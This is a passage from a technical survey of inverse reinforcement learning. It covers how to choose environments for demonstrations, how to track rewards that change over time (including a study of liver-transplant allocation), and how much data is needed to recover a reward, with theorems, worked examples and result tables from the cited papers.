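Ruling out as much volume as possible can waste demonstrations on squares that no good route passes through. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the environment where the remaining uncertainty would cause the largest loss. The observer draws many rewards that fit the demonstrations so far. For each available environment, the observer finds the policy with the lowest average loss over these rewards, then asks for a demonstration in the environment where that lowest average loss is highest.

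In one experiment, the observer could move the obstacles in a maze with three goals and strips of lava, then watch the expert make two trips through each resulting maze. After three mazes, the method had located all three goals and nearly all the lava. When the maze was fixed, the expert visited only the nearest goal. Trips through three randomly generated mazes also did not reveal all the goals.

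For problems with continuous states, the authors replaced the sampled rewards with separate estimates from each environment used so far. Every method received 50 trajectories. The table shows how well the inferred rewards worked in ten new environments, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Problem | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
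| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Randomly varying the environments clearly helped in Hopper and HalfCheetah. The evidence for selecting them carefully is weaker. Compared with random environments, carefully selected ones raised the scores in the maze and Swimmer, but standard errors of up to 12 points leave those gains uncertain, and scores in the other two problems were slightly lower. Swimmer was also unusual because behavioural cloning from one environment scored 130.

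In the continuous maze, adding trajectories from one environment barely improved performance. With chosen environments, performance rose until about 25 trajectories and then levelled off at about 65. Kleine Buening and colleagues give no bound on the number of demonstrations their method needs.

### Information as curvature

In 2026, Villin and colleagues provided such a bound for entropy-regularised experts and rewards that are linear in known features. The observer has a fixed list of environments and picks one in each round. The information from a demonstration is the curvature of the loss, and information from different environments adds up. Let Hₖ be the total after k demonstrations, θ̂ the estimated weights and θ* the true ones. Once the total is large enough, with probability at least 1 − δ,

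(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀHₖ(θ̂ − θ*) ≤ 40D log(3Dk/(βδ)),

where β is the temperature. With deterministic dynamics, D is β times the number of reward directions that the listed environments can reveal together, and with random dynamics it can be larger. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate. It is narrow in directions with plenty of information and wide in the others.

To choose the next environment, the method computes each candidate's information gain. For each direction, it divides the information from one more demonstration in that environment by the total so far. The information gain is the largest of these ratios.

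Suppose a trip on floor A gives 10 units of information about r, the reward at the charging point, and 0.1 about q, the reward at a crowded square. A trip on floor B gives 0.1 about r and 5 about q. After ten trips on A, the totals are 100 for r and 1 for q. Another trip on A has a gain of 0.1 and a trip on B has a gain of 5, so the rule chooses B ten times before returning to A. With a temperature of 1, the typical error is one divided by the square root of the information.

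| Trips | Typical error in r | Typical error in q |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on A | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 20 on A | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 10 on A and 10 on B | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 510 on A | 0.01 | 0.14 |

For learning q, ten trips on B are worth 500 more on A.

### Why the transfer error falls as 1/n

Villin and colleagues proved that the loss in any listed environment is at most its information gain times the right-hand side of the ellipsoid bound. The environment with the largest gain therefore has the weakest guarantee, and a demonstration there improves that guarantee.

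The proof then limits the gains. Let u be the number of directions that the environments can together reveal. Each demonstration adds a limited amount of information, so over n rounds the sum of the logarithms of the information in these directions can grow by at most order u log n. The gains of the chosen environments add up to roughly this growth, so their average is at most of order (u log n)/n. Gains never rise as information accumulates, and the rule always picks approximately the largest, so after n rounds no environment can have a gain far above that average.

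Multiplying by the ellipsoid bound gives a worst loss of order Du/n, apart from logarithms, so doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves it. The rate is 1/n rather than 1/√n because the loss includes the entropy bonus, which makes the loss from a small reward error proportional to the square of that error. The length of the list doesn't appear in this rate, but it replaces u in the bound for an observer who cycles through the environments. The guarantee for active selection is therefore better when the list is longer than u.

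For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra bias term for directions that matter there but that no listed environment reveals. Only a better list can reduce this term. For example, if none of the listed floors lets the robot reach the loading bay, demonstrations on those floors can't show what the robot would do for a reward at the loading bay.

### The need for a first estimate

How much information an environment provides depends on the true reward, which the observer doesn't know. In the earlier example with two possible trips, an observer who believed that r was 0.9 when it was really 0 would overestimate the information from that floor by a factor of about 240.

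Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up that cycles through all the environments until the information in every direction the environments can reveal exceeds a threshold. The estimate is then close enough to the truth that the estimated gains are within a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 of the true gains, and active selection can start.

The threshold is extremely cautious. With trips of 100 steps and a temperature of 0.05, as in the experiments, and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the condition can't hold until there are more than ten million demonstrations. The experiments used 100 demonstrations, with the warm-up set to a third of them, and also tested starting active selection immediately.

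One set of experiments used random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and ten environments. When all the environments revealed the same directions, the choice among them made no difference. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The listed environments differed from one another to a similar degree in the middle column, while some were much more distinctive than others in the last column.

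| Method | Similar differences | Unequal differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Warm-up, then active | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Cycling through all environments | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

Most of the benefit in the middle column came from variety alone. Selection mattered more when a few environments contained information that the others lacked.

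Active selection reduced the number of trajectories most in a set of 100 mazes, where the version without a warm-up needed 20 to match what cycling achieved with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up with the one without after about 60. The rule often chose mazes in which the robot couldn't reach any goal, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that such mazes yield no information. An entropy-regularised expert in an open maze without reachable goals moves completely at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally good. A perfect expert could do anything there, so its behaviour wouldn't show whether some squares were better than others.

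In the random problems with unequal differences, a warm-up of one third raised the final loss on the listed environments by about 15 per cent, and cycling the whole time roughly tripled the loss. The authors suggest that active selection may already begin with environments that reveal new directions, and so provide its own first estimate.

They also tested a version that chooses every environment in advance, as if the reward were zero. It did nearly as well in the random problems, with a loss of 13.5 on new environments, but in the mazes it did worse than cycling. The method therefore seems to need far less initial data than the proof requires, but the maze results suggest that selection should at least respond to the demonstrations as they arrive.

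### Linear rewards, known dynamics and a known noise level

The simulated experts in these experiments followed the assumed model exactly, and the reward class had a separate number for every state and action. The results therefore don't show what happens when the features leave out something the reward depends on.

In that case, a well-chosen environment can mislead the observer. Suppose r is really 0.75, and the shortest way around the wall passes through a crowded square, where the robot receives a penalty of 1 on its second move. The trip to the customer is then worth 5.90 − 0.81 = 5.09, less than the 5.47 for the charging point, so the robot goes to charge. An observer whose reward class has no feature for crowds concludes that r is above 0.81. Repeating the trip makes this wrong conclusion look more certain.

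Villin and colleagues' method also requires known dynamics. Rolland and colleagues warn that small estimation errors can change the rank of a matrix, so their test can be misleading when it uses estimated dynamics. For example, two identical floors will rarely produce identical estimates, so the test may treat them as different. Exploring unknown dynamics also takes more data.

If the learner assumes a noise level, or temperature, that is 10 per cent too high, it infers a reward that is 10 per cent too large. Villin and colleagues proved that the resulting loss grows at most with the square of the temperature error, so the loss from a 20 per cent error can be four times the loss from a 10 per cent error. More demonstrations don't remove this loss, because it arises from the learner also acting with the wrong amount of noise. If the learner planned without noise, it would choose the same routes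 with the rescaled reward as with the true one.

All these methods assume that the expert's underlying reward stays the same in every round. Adaptive selection makes this harder to guarantee because the observer must update the estimate and change the environment between demonstrations, which gives the reward more time to change.

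## Following a reward that changes over time (2017 to 2025)

If the reward changes while the observer is collecting recordings, older recordings become misleading, as when the customer on the delivery floor moved. The tracking error is the gap between the current estimate and the changing reward.

### An illustration of how far back to look

A simplified model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the tracking error depends on the amount of data. Suppose one number in the reward, such as r at the charging point, rises by d from each recording to the next. Every recording gives an independent reading of the current value, with noise of standard deviation s, and the observer averages the last n readings. The noise contributes s²/n to the expected squared error. The readings are on average about n/2 recordings old, so the average also lags behind the current value by about dn/2. Together,

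squared error ≈ s²/n + (dn/2)².

A longer window lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest at n = (2s²/d²)^(1/3). The table shows the case s = 1 and d = 0.01, where the best window is about 27.

| Readings averaged | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.26 |
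| 1,000 | 0.001 | 25 | 25 |

Recording the expert more often lowers the minimum of 0.055, but watching for longer doesn't, because the additional recordings soon become too old to help. With eight times as many recordings per day, the reward drifts an eighth as much between recordings and the squared error falls to a quarter of its previous value, compared with an eighth if the reward were fixed.

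The pattern of change matters as well as its speed. If the value moves up or down at random by 0.01 each time, many of the steps cancel, so the best window is about 170 readings and the squared error is only about 0.012.

### One update per observation

An observer that averages over a window has to store the recordings in it. In *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, Li and Burdick (2017) proposed a method that stores only the latest observation and the current reward parameters. One of their examples is a household robot that adapts to a user whose preferences may change in the long run.

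For each observed action, the method computes how likely a noisy expert with the current reward would be to take it. It then moves the parameters a small step to make that action more likely. This requires the derivative of each action's value with respect to the reward. The usual formula takes a maximum over actions, which has no derivative where two actions tie, so Li and Burdick replace the maximum with a smooth approximation.

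They tested the method on simulated grids with 150,000 state-action pairs, and the correlation between the estimated and true rewards rose as observations arrived. In a simulated home, a cleaning robot learned from 5,000 movements which areas a person used most. With a neural-network reward, the robot used less energy than one that cleaned everywhere equally. The true reward never changed in these tests, so they don't measure how well the method follows a changing reward.

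Whether such a method can track a change depends on its step size. For a single value, the update is

new estimate = old estimate + μ × (reading − old estimate).

With a constant step size μ, each new reading multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 1 − μ. In the drift example, the squared error for small μ is about s²μ/2 + d²/μ², which is the earlier formula with n = 2/μ. The step size therefore sets the memory length, and a step of 0.074 does as well as a window of 27 readings. Steps that shrink as 1/t suit a fixed reward learned from an unfinished trajectory, but they make the estimate respond more and more slowly to change.

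Li and Burdick used a constant step size of 0.00001 for linear rewards. For a likelihood, the length of the memory depends on the curvature as well as the step size. If the curvature were 1, this step size would correspond to a window of 200,000 observations, more than the whole test contained. Such a long memory suits a fixed reward, but the estimate would take a long time to reflect a change in preferences.

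### Artificial data when real data run out

A different difficulty arises when the expert is a machine that steers towards a target. Once it gets there, it has nothing left to correct, so further observations have values close to zero and add little information about the reward. The early observations, when the machine is still far from the target, would be the most informative. But in *Online inverse reinforcement learning with limited data* (Self, Mahmud and colleagues, 2020), the observer has to learn the dynamics at the same time, so it doesn't yet have a good model to interpret those observations with.

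Their solution is to estimate the machine's controller, the rule that gives its correction for each deviation from the target:

1. Fit the controller to the observed deviations and corrections, which doesn't require the dynamics.
2. Pick states at random and compute what the fitted controller would do there.
3. Estimate the reward from these artificial state-action pairs, using the latest model of the dynamics.

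In the simulation, the true controller consisted of only two numbers, so the short approach to the target was enough to estimate it. The reward estimate converged to the true reward with the artificial data but barely moved without it. The artificial pairs preserve information from the early observations until the model of the dynamics is good enough to make it useful, but they add no new information about the machine.

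Self and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated reward eventually stays below a bound, provided the stored data are varied enough. The bound depends on the remaining errors in the controller and the dynamics, and on how well the features can represent the reward. The proof assumes a fixed reward. If the reward changed, a controller fitted to the old behaviour would keep generating data about the old reward until it adapted.

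### Jumps slower or faster than the estimator

Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, analysed how an observer can track a reward that jumps between a finite number of versions. The observer watches agents that are still improving their behaviour in small steps. It sees each agent's current parameters, such as those of a policy, and a noisy estimate of the direction in which the reward increases, which ordinary demonstrations don't reveal.

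The observer keeps its own point in the parameter space. After every observation, it moves the point in the reported direction, by an amount that depends on how close the agent was to it, and adds random noise. In the long run, the point visits each location with a frequency proportional to exp(cR), where R is the reward there and c is a constant. The logarithm of the visit frequencies therefore gives the reward, up to its scale and an added constant.

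In the tracking analysis, a hidden Markov chain selects the current version of the reward. At every step it jumps with a probability proportional to a small number η, while the observer's step size is μ. The observer doesn't know the chain. Krishnamurthy and Yin proved what happens as μ goes to zero:

| Speed of the reward | What the estimator follows |
|---|---|
| Much slower than the estimator (η much smaller than μ) | Effectively one constant reward, the initial one |
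| As fast as the estimator (η proportional to μ) | The current reward, with a change of direction at every jump |
| Much faster than the estimator (η much larger than μ) | The average of all versions, weighted by their long-run share of time |

With a step size of 0.001, the estimator needs on the order of 1,000 observations to move appreciably. Relative to the estimator, a reward that jumps about once in a million observations changes slowly, and one that jumps about once in 30 changes quickly. Suppose the customer on the delivery floor moves often between two addresses, spending 70 per cent of the time at one and 30 per cent at the other. The estimator will settle on a reward of 0.7 at the first address and 0.3 at the second. These values describe the long-run average but not the reward at any given moment, because the customer is only ever at one address at a time.

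Grouping observations into blocks shows why there are three cases. Each block is long enough to average out the noise but too short for the estimator to move far. A fast reward passes through all its versions within one block, so only their average affects the estimator. When the reward and the estimator change at the same speed, the reward is unlikely to jump within any one block, but it does jump over the many blocks that the estimator needs to move far.

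The theorem describes a limit and doesn't give the tracking error after a given number of observations. The middle case is also less favourable than it may appear, because the reward can jump before the observer's point has visited enough places for the frequencies to reflect the current version. Krishnamurthy (2025) returns to this approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, mainly for sensors such as radars, and lists a finite-sample analysis as future work.

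### Dividing the record into periods

If the reward changes abruptly but rarely, the observer can fit a separate reward to each period, but each estimate then uses less data. Suppose a value differs by Δ between two periods with m readings each, and the noise in each reading has standard deviation s. Separate averages have an expected squared error of s²/m, while one pooled average has s²/(2m) + Δ²/4. Separate averages are therefore better only if Δ is larger than s√(2/m), which is 0.2 when s = 1 and m = 50.

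This calculation assumes that the observer knows when the value changed. Zhu and colleagues make the same assumption when they fit a separate reward to each of an expert's subgoals. In 2021, Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues proposed a method that detects the change points from the data and then estimates a reward for each interval.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the explanation with the fewest reward switches. Their expert is entropy-regularised and repeats the same schedule in every trajectory, like an animal that explores, then looks for water, then goes home. The observer knows the dynamics and estimates a separate policy for each time step.

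Without a further assumption, such a record says very little about the reward. Potential shaping can now use a different potential at every time step, so even a constant reward has compatible alternatives that change all the time. The algorithm of Shehab and colleagues works backwards:

1. Start at the last time step.
2. Extend the interval back as far as one constant reward can explain the policies in it.
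3. Place a switch there and start a new interval.

A reward that explains an interval also explains every part of it, so ending an interval sooner than necessary never lets the next one reach further back. The later rewards don't restrict the choice either, because adding the same potential shaping at every step of an interval adjusts the value at its end and keeps the reward constant. The algorithm therefore finds the smallest possible number of switches, and it runs in polynomial time.

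Estimated policies contain sampling errors, which can look like small changes in the reward. Shehab and colleagues therefore allow each log-probability a margin. If a state appears n times at a given time step and an action there has a probability of at least p, the error in its estimated log-probability is at most

e/(p − e), where e = √(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. They tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with 50 time steps and five switches. The last column compares the inferred periods with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random periods score 0 on average.

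| Trajectories | Switches found (of 5) | Agreement with the true periods |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

Small datasets lead to too few switches in these results because their wider margin can let one constant reward fit several periods. If visits are spread evenly over the 25 squares and each of the five actions has a probability of 0.2, the margin at the test's confidence level is 0.14 with 200,000 trajectories and 0.02 with 8 million.

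The guarantee applies to each log-probability separately. The test involved 6,250 of them, each with a failure probability of up to 0.0001, so the union bound allows a 62.5 per cent chance that at least one lies outside its margin. The guarantee also doesn't limit the error in the switch times. A bigger practical restriction is that the schedule has to repeat. A person whose preferences change once provides only one trajectory, far too little for this method.

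Shehab and colleagues also tried assuming instead that the reward at every time step is a weighted sum of a few unknown features. They gave this version the expert's exact policy in an open grid, then used the inferred reward to predict behaviour in a grid with barriers. The log-likelihood was −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for a method with one constant reward. Allowing the reward to change clearly helped in this test, but there was no sampling error because the method was given the exact policy.

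### Twenty-five years of liver transplants

Priorities can also change gradually, without clear periods. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, studied how the allocation of donor livers in the United States changed between 1995 and 2020. The data record which patients were waiting for each available organ and which of them received it. The contextual bandit in the title is a decision problem in which each choice earns a reward but doesn't affect the choices available later, so the expert doesn't need to plan ahead.

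In this model, the true reward is fixed, but the decision-makers don't know it. They act on beliefs about the importance of each of eight features, such as age or blood test results, and revise these beliefs as they see outcomes. The observer sees the patients and the decisions but not the rewards, and tries to reconstruct the decision-makers' beliefs at each point in time.

Hüyük and colleagues developed two methods. The first assumes that the decision-makers learn by Bayes's rule. It alternates between sampling the rewards they might have seen and improving the estimates of the true reward and the initial beliefs. The second makes no assumption about how they learn and treats their beliefs as a random walk, so large changes from one decision to the next are unlikely. The estimate for each decision therefore also uses neighbouring decisions, including later ones that a method working in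 real time wouldn't have yet. In the drift illustration, averaging equal numbers of readings from before and after a date would cancel the lag from a steady drift.

The second method found that two blood measures, creatinine and INR (a measure of clotting), had little influence in 2000 and became much more important over the following years. MELD, a severity score that gives both measures a high weight, came into use in 2002. Their importance fell towards the end of the decade, as more patients received exceptions from the score, and rose again after 2015, when new rules limited the exceptions. The method's input did not include these events. Bilirubin is also part of the score, but its importance did not start to rise until 2008, and Hüyük and colleagues offer only possible explanations for the delay.

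No one knows the true beliefs behind the real decisions, so they measured accuracy with simulated decision-makers choosing among real patients. They included a version of the method by Likmeta and colleagues. The table gives the average error in the estimated weights for four of the seven types of decision-maker.

| Method | Fixed beliefs | Bayesian learner | One sudden change | Steady change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
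| One reward for the whole record | 0.252 | 0.206 | 0.262 | 0.165 |
| Five equal periods | 0.294 | 0.369 | 0.333 | 0.289 |
| Five periods with detected change points | 0.272 | 0.334 | 0.294 | 0.282 |
| Ten periods with detected change points | 0.409 | 0.462 | 0.374 | 0.376 |
| Bayesian learning model | 0.120 | 0.140 | 0.234 | 0.153 |
| Random-walk model | 0.201 | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

Dividing the record did worse than fitting a single reward, even for the decision-maker whose beliefs changed suddenly. Choosing the change points from the data helped a little, but each of the five periods still had only about a fifth of the decisions, and the method estimated each period's reward independently. The random-walk model shares information between periods and did better than a single reward in all four columns. With five runs per setting, some of the differences are uncertain, especially for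 fixed beliefs, where the standard error for the single reward was 0.24. For steady change, the standard errors were about 0.01 for the single reward and the random-walk model, and 0.02 for the five detected periods.

### A changing reward or an expert who is still learning

The transplant data show that priorities changed, but not why. Doctors may have kept the same goal and learned which patients benefit most, or the new rules may have changed their goal. In the random-walk model, each decision depends only on the weights in use at the time, so both explanations predict the same decisions. The introduction of MELD changed the rules, so the second explanation is plausible for at least part of the shift.

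If the expert is learning about a fixed reward, all the recordings are evidence about that reward, including those of early mistakes, but if the reward itself has changed, the early recordings are mostly out of date.

To separate the two explanations, the observer needs a model of how people learn. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. One delivers an apple and the other a banana, but there is some chance that the outcomes are swapped. Someone who knows the odds and prefers apples will tend to press the button more likely to deliver one. If both buttons are equally likely to deliver an apple, the choice makes no difference to someone who knows the odds, and the observer learns nothing about their taste from it. A learner who doesn't know the odds starts by choosing at random. If the first press delivers an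 apple and the learner presses the same button again, the observer has evidence that the learner likes apples, even if both buttons are equally likely to deliver one.

A learner can therefore reveal more than an experienced expert. In a 5-by-5 grid, learners were more informative than experienced experts when all the demonstrators chose rather noisily, but less informative when they chose more consistently.

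After 181 trajectories, an observer who mistook a learner for an experienced expert, or the reverse, gave the true reward a probability barely above 4 per cent, the chance of guessing it at random from the grid's 25 possible rewards. An observer who knew that the demonstrator was learning but had some details of the learning rule wrong usually did much better. For one type of learner, this observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent over most of the range of assumed rules. The simplest precaution is to let people practise before recording them, which Giles and Chan note is already common.

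Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, infer the reward directly from changes in the agent's behaviour. They assume the agent improves its policy by a known kind of gradient step that makes actions followed by higher rewards more likely. The observer groups successive trajectories into bundles, estimates one policy per bundle, and looks for the reward that would explain the change from each policy to the next.

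Choosing the bundle size raises the same problem as choosing the window in the drift illustration. Let B be the number of trajectories in a bundle, T the number of steps in each, N the number of candidate policies, and c the largest change in the agent's action probabilities from one trajectory to the next. With probability at least (1 − δ)², the expected squared error in the estimate of the bundle's first policy is at most

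4γc(B − 1)/(1 − γ) + 4 log(N/δ)/(BT) + 2c²(B − 1)².

The middle term is the sampling error, which falls as the bundle size B grows. The other two terms come from the changes in the policy and grow with B, so an intermediate B gives the smallest bound.

In the experiment, an agent learned to cross a 7-by-7 grid over 5,000 trajectories, and an observer inferred the reward from them in bundles of 15. The inferred reward correctly located the goal. A new policy trained on it earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the agent's own policy. The first 750 trajectories were enough to show the rough shape of the reward, long before the agent had finished learning.

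The bound is too loose to explain this success. An agent that starts by choosing evenly among three actions and ends up almost always taking one changes its probabilities by about 0.67. Even if this change were spread evenly over 5,000 trajectories, c would be about 0.00013. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, the first term of the bound alone would then be about 7.5, while the squared error cannot exceed 1. The bundle size was chosen by looking at how quickly the estimated policies changed.

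The results of Hüyük and colleagues also show that the accuracy of the estimated reward depends on the learning model. For a simulated decision-maker who learned by Bayes's rule without deliberately exploring, their Bayesian method estimated the fixed true reward with an error of 0.141, compared with 0.266 for a method that ignored learning. For one who learned and then partly forgot, the errors were 0.246 and 0.251, so the learning model no longer helped. A third method, which assumed that later decisions earn more than earlier ones, had errors above 1.4 in every case, while giving all the features equal weight had an error of 0.477. The assumption fails because the patients also vary, and a sicker patient may do worse under a better policy.

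An observer who can collect more data could look for behaviour that the two explanations predict differently. If the delivery robot starts avoiding a corridor after being delayed there several times, it has probably learned something about the corridor. If it changes its route when nothing unusual has happened, a new goal is more likely. The observer could also return the expert to an environment it already knew well, such as the old floor of a building. The expert should behave as before there if it has only learned about a new floor, but differently if its goal has changed.

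## How much data it takes to recover the reward itself (2019 to 2026)

An observer tracking a changing reward must make each estimate from a limited number of recordings. Even for a fixed reward, the early theory calculated only how many recordings are enough to match the expert's performance. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) gave what they believed was the first guarantee that, with enough data, the inferred reward makes the expert's policy optimal.

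### A margin between the expert's action and the others

Their observer knows the expert's action in every state and uses data only to estimate the dynamics. Ng and Russell's condition then gives one inequality, F·R ≥ 0, for each state and each action that the expert doesn't take there. The vector F depends on the dynamics. Geometrically, a compatible reward is a direction R that has all the vectors F on one side, and there are three possibilities:

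- The vectors surround the origin. No reward except zero is compatible.
- Other rewards are compatible, but under each of them the expert's action ties with another action somewhere. The smallest error in the estimated dynamics can turn the tie the wrong way, so no finite number of samples is enough.
- Some reward makes the expert's action strictly better than every alternative.

Komanduru and Honorio assume that some reward whose absolute values add up to 1 satisfies F·R ≥ β in every inequality, for some margin β > 0. In the three-square corridor, where the expert always moves right, a reward of 1 at the customer's square gives F·R values of 0.9, 1.9 and 1, so β is at least 0.9.

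Their method picks the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies F̂·R ≥ 1 for all the estimated vectors F̂. The proof that it works has three steps:

1. Suppose every entry of F̂ is within e of the true value. For any reward R, F̂·R then differs from F·R by at most e times the sum of R's absolute values.
2. Take the reward with margin β and multiply it by 1/(β − e). It satisfies all the estimated inequalities, and its absolute values add up to 1/(β − e). The method's solution has the smallest possible sum, so its own sum is no larger.
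3. Under the true dynamics, F·R for the solution is therefore at least 1 − e/(β − e). This is zero or more if e is at most β/2.

With n states and k actions, the dynamics are accurate enough with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

64/(αβ²) × (((n − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² × log(4nk/δ),

where α is a lower limit on the probability of reaching each state in one step from the start. For fixed α, β and γ, this grows as n² log(nk). But the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1, so if a single action has to reach every state, α is at most 1/n and the growth is closer to n³.

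The constants are large too. With three states, two actions, β = 0.9, α = 1/3, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula requires about 115 million samples. Lowering the discount factor to 0.1 reduces this to 3,200.

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then asked how many samples any method needs at minimum. They constructed a family of problems with two actions. The expert's action leads to every state with equal probability, and the other action changes these probabilities slightly, in a different way in each problem. Each problem has a reward that makes the expert's action optimal only in that problem, so a learner that finds the right reward has also identified the problem.

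By Fano's inequality, if m samples carry I units of information about which of N problems is the true one, the learner fails with probability at least 1 − (I + log 2)/log N. The problems are so alike that I grows slowly with m, so for large n the learner fails at least half the time unless m is at least of order n log n.

This result applies to a margin of about 1/√(2n³). At that margin, the 2019 upper bound is of order n⁵ log(nk), even if α is constant. For smaller margins, the lower bound is of order log n/(n²β²). In a simulation with seven states, seven actions and β ≈ 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 samples, while the upper bound for a 5 per cent chance of failure is over 200 million, even with α set to 1. All five methods tested, including Ng and Russell's, found a suitable reward in fewer than half the trials when the number of samples was near or below the lower bound. Some did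 better when the number was well above it.

### Estimating every compatible reward

A reward can pass this test and still be far from the true one. The reward a method returns, and any guarantee about it, depend on the rule for selecting among compatible rewards, such as choosing the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues instead studied how accurately an observer can estimate the whole set of compatible rewards in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021). If the expert is perfect, this set always contains the true reward, and the observer can choose a selection rule later.

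They showed that a reward is compatible exactly when it has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state) − A(s, a) × N(s, a).

Here N(s, a) is 1 if the expert never takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. V can be any function of the state, and A can be any non-negative function of the state and action. V turns out to be the value of each state to the expert, and A the loss from taking an action that the expert avoids.

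On the delivery floor with the true reward, V is 7.29 at the start and 8.1 one square closer to the customer. For driving right, the formula gives 7.29 − 0.9 × 8.1 = 0, which is correct because the starting square carries no reward. For staying put, it gives 7.29 − 0.9 × 7.29 − A, which is also 0 if A is 0.729. Other choices of V and A give other rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour. For example, setting V to 0 and A to 1 everywhere gives a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others, which describes the behaviour without explaining it.

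The Hausdorff distance measures how far an estimated set is from the true one. It is the largest gap between a reward in either set and the closest reward in the other. Suppose only r, the reward at the charging point, is unknown. If the compatible values run from −1 to 0.59 and the estimated ones from −1 to 0.65, the distance is 0.06. Even if the distance were zero, r could be anywhere between −1 and 0.59.

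### How errors in the policy and the dynamics reach the reward

The formula makes errors easy to trace. Take any compatible reward, keep its V and A, and replace the true policy and dynamics by the estimated ones. The result is compatible with the estimates, and it differs from the original reward by at most

A(s, a), if the observer wrongly believes that the expert takes action a in state s,

plus γ × |true expected V of the next state − estimated expected V|.

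The policy error depends only on whether the expert ever takes an action, because any action a perfect expert takes, however rarely, is optimal. If the expert always takes the same action in a state, one observation of that state removes this error. If the expert splits between equally good actions, the observer has to see all of them, since missing one causes a similar error in the opposite direction. For an action that the expert takes 1 per cent of the time, the observer needs 299 observations in that state to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

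Errors in the dynamics shrink more gradually. Suppose a move fails 10 per cent of the time, the observer estimates 15 per cent, and success leads to a square whose V is 1 higher. The reward for that move is then off by 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.045.

Adjusting a reward in this way can push it outside the permitted range of −1 to 1. In 2023 Metelli and colleagues solved this by dividing the adjusted reward by 1 plus the largest error, which at most doubles the error. They also found that the result depends on letting the reward vary with the action. Suppose the true reward is 1 at a good square and −1 at a bad one. The expert's action leads to the good square with probability 50.1 per cent, and the alternative leads there with probability 50 per cent. An observer who estimates 49.9 per cent for the expert's action will conclude that the expert prefers the bad square. If rewards depend only on the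 square, every reward compatible with this estimate differs from the true reward by at least 1, however small the error in the probability. If rewards can also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the expert's action corrects for the mistake.

Many methods assume that rewards depend only on the state. Komanduru and Honorio's method does too, but its margin condition rules out such reversals once the dynamics are estimated accurately enough.

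For an observer with a simulator and an expert who always takes the same action in each state, the 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues proved that the number of queries needs to be at most of order

γ²SA/((1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)²ε²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. S and A are now the numbers of states and actions, γ′ is the discount factor in a second environment where someone will use the reward, and ε is the permitted error in the values there. With 16 squares, five actions, discount factors of 0.9 and ε = 1, this is 648,000 before constants. A value error of ε can still lead to a performance loss of 2ε/(1 − γ′), or 20 in this case, more than any policy can earn when the customer's square gives 1 per step.

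The bound holds only if every reward that is compatible in the first environment is also compatible in the second. With the wall on the delivery floor, this condition fails for r = 0.9. Skalse and Abate proved that, for a wide class of expert models, data from one environment cannot guarantee a reward whose optimal policies are right under different dynamics.

Inferred rewards can still transfer in practice. Metelli and colleagues tested this on a three-by-three grid with an obstacle in the middle. The obstacle stopped the agent 80 per cent of the time in the original environment and between 0 and 80 per cent of the time in the new ones. A directly copied policy performed worse the more the obstacle changed, while the inferred reward led to an optimal policy. In another problem, with six states and ten actions, they tested a version of their method that chose queries by their likely effect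 on performance. It came close to the optimum with less than half as many queries as uniform sampling needed, although uniform sampling seemed better at first.

### The minimax bound for simulator queries

In 2023 Metelli and colleagues proved that the number of queries necessary to estimate the whole set of compatible rewards is, in the worst case, at least of order

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S).

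H is the number of time steps in a trip, ε is the permitted Hausdorff distance, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The rewards lie between −1 and 1. H³ applies when the dynamics can differ at every time step. If they stay the same, it becomes H², and the exact version is

H²SA/(512ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5),

for δ up to 1/32, at least nine states, two actions and 12 time steps.

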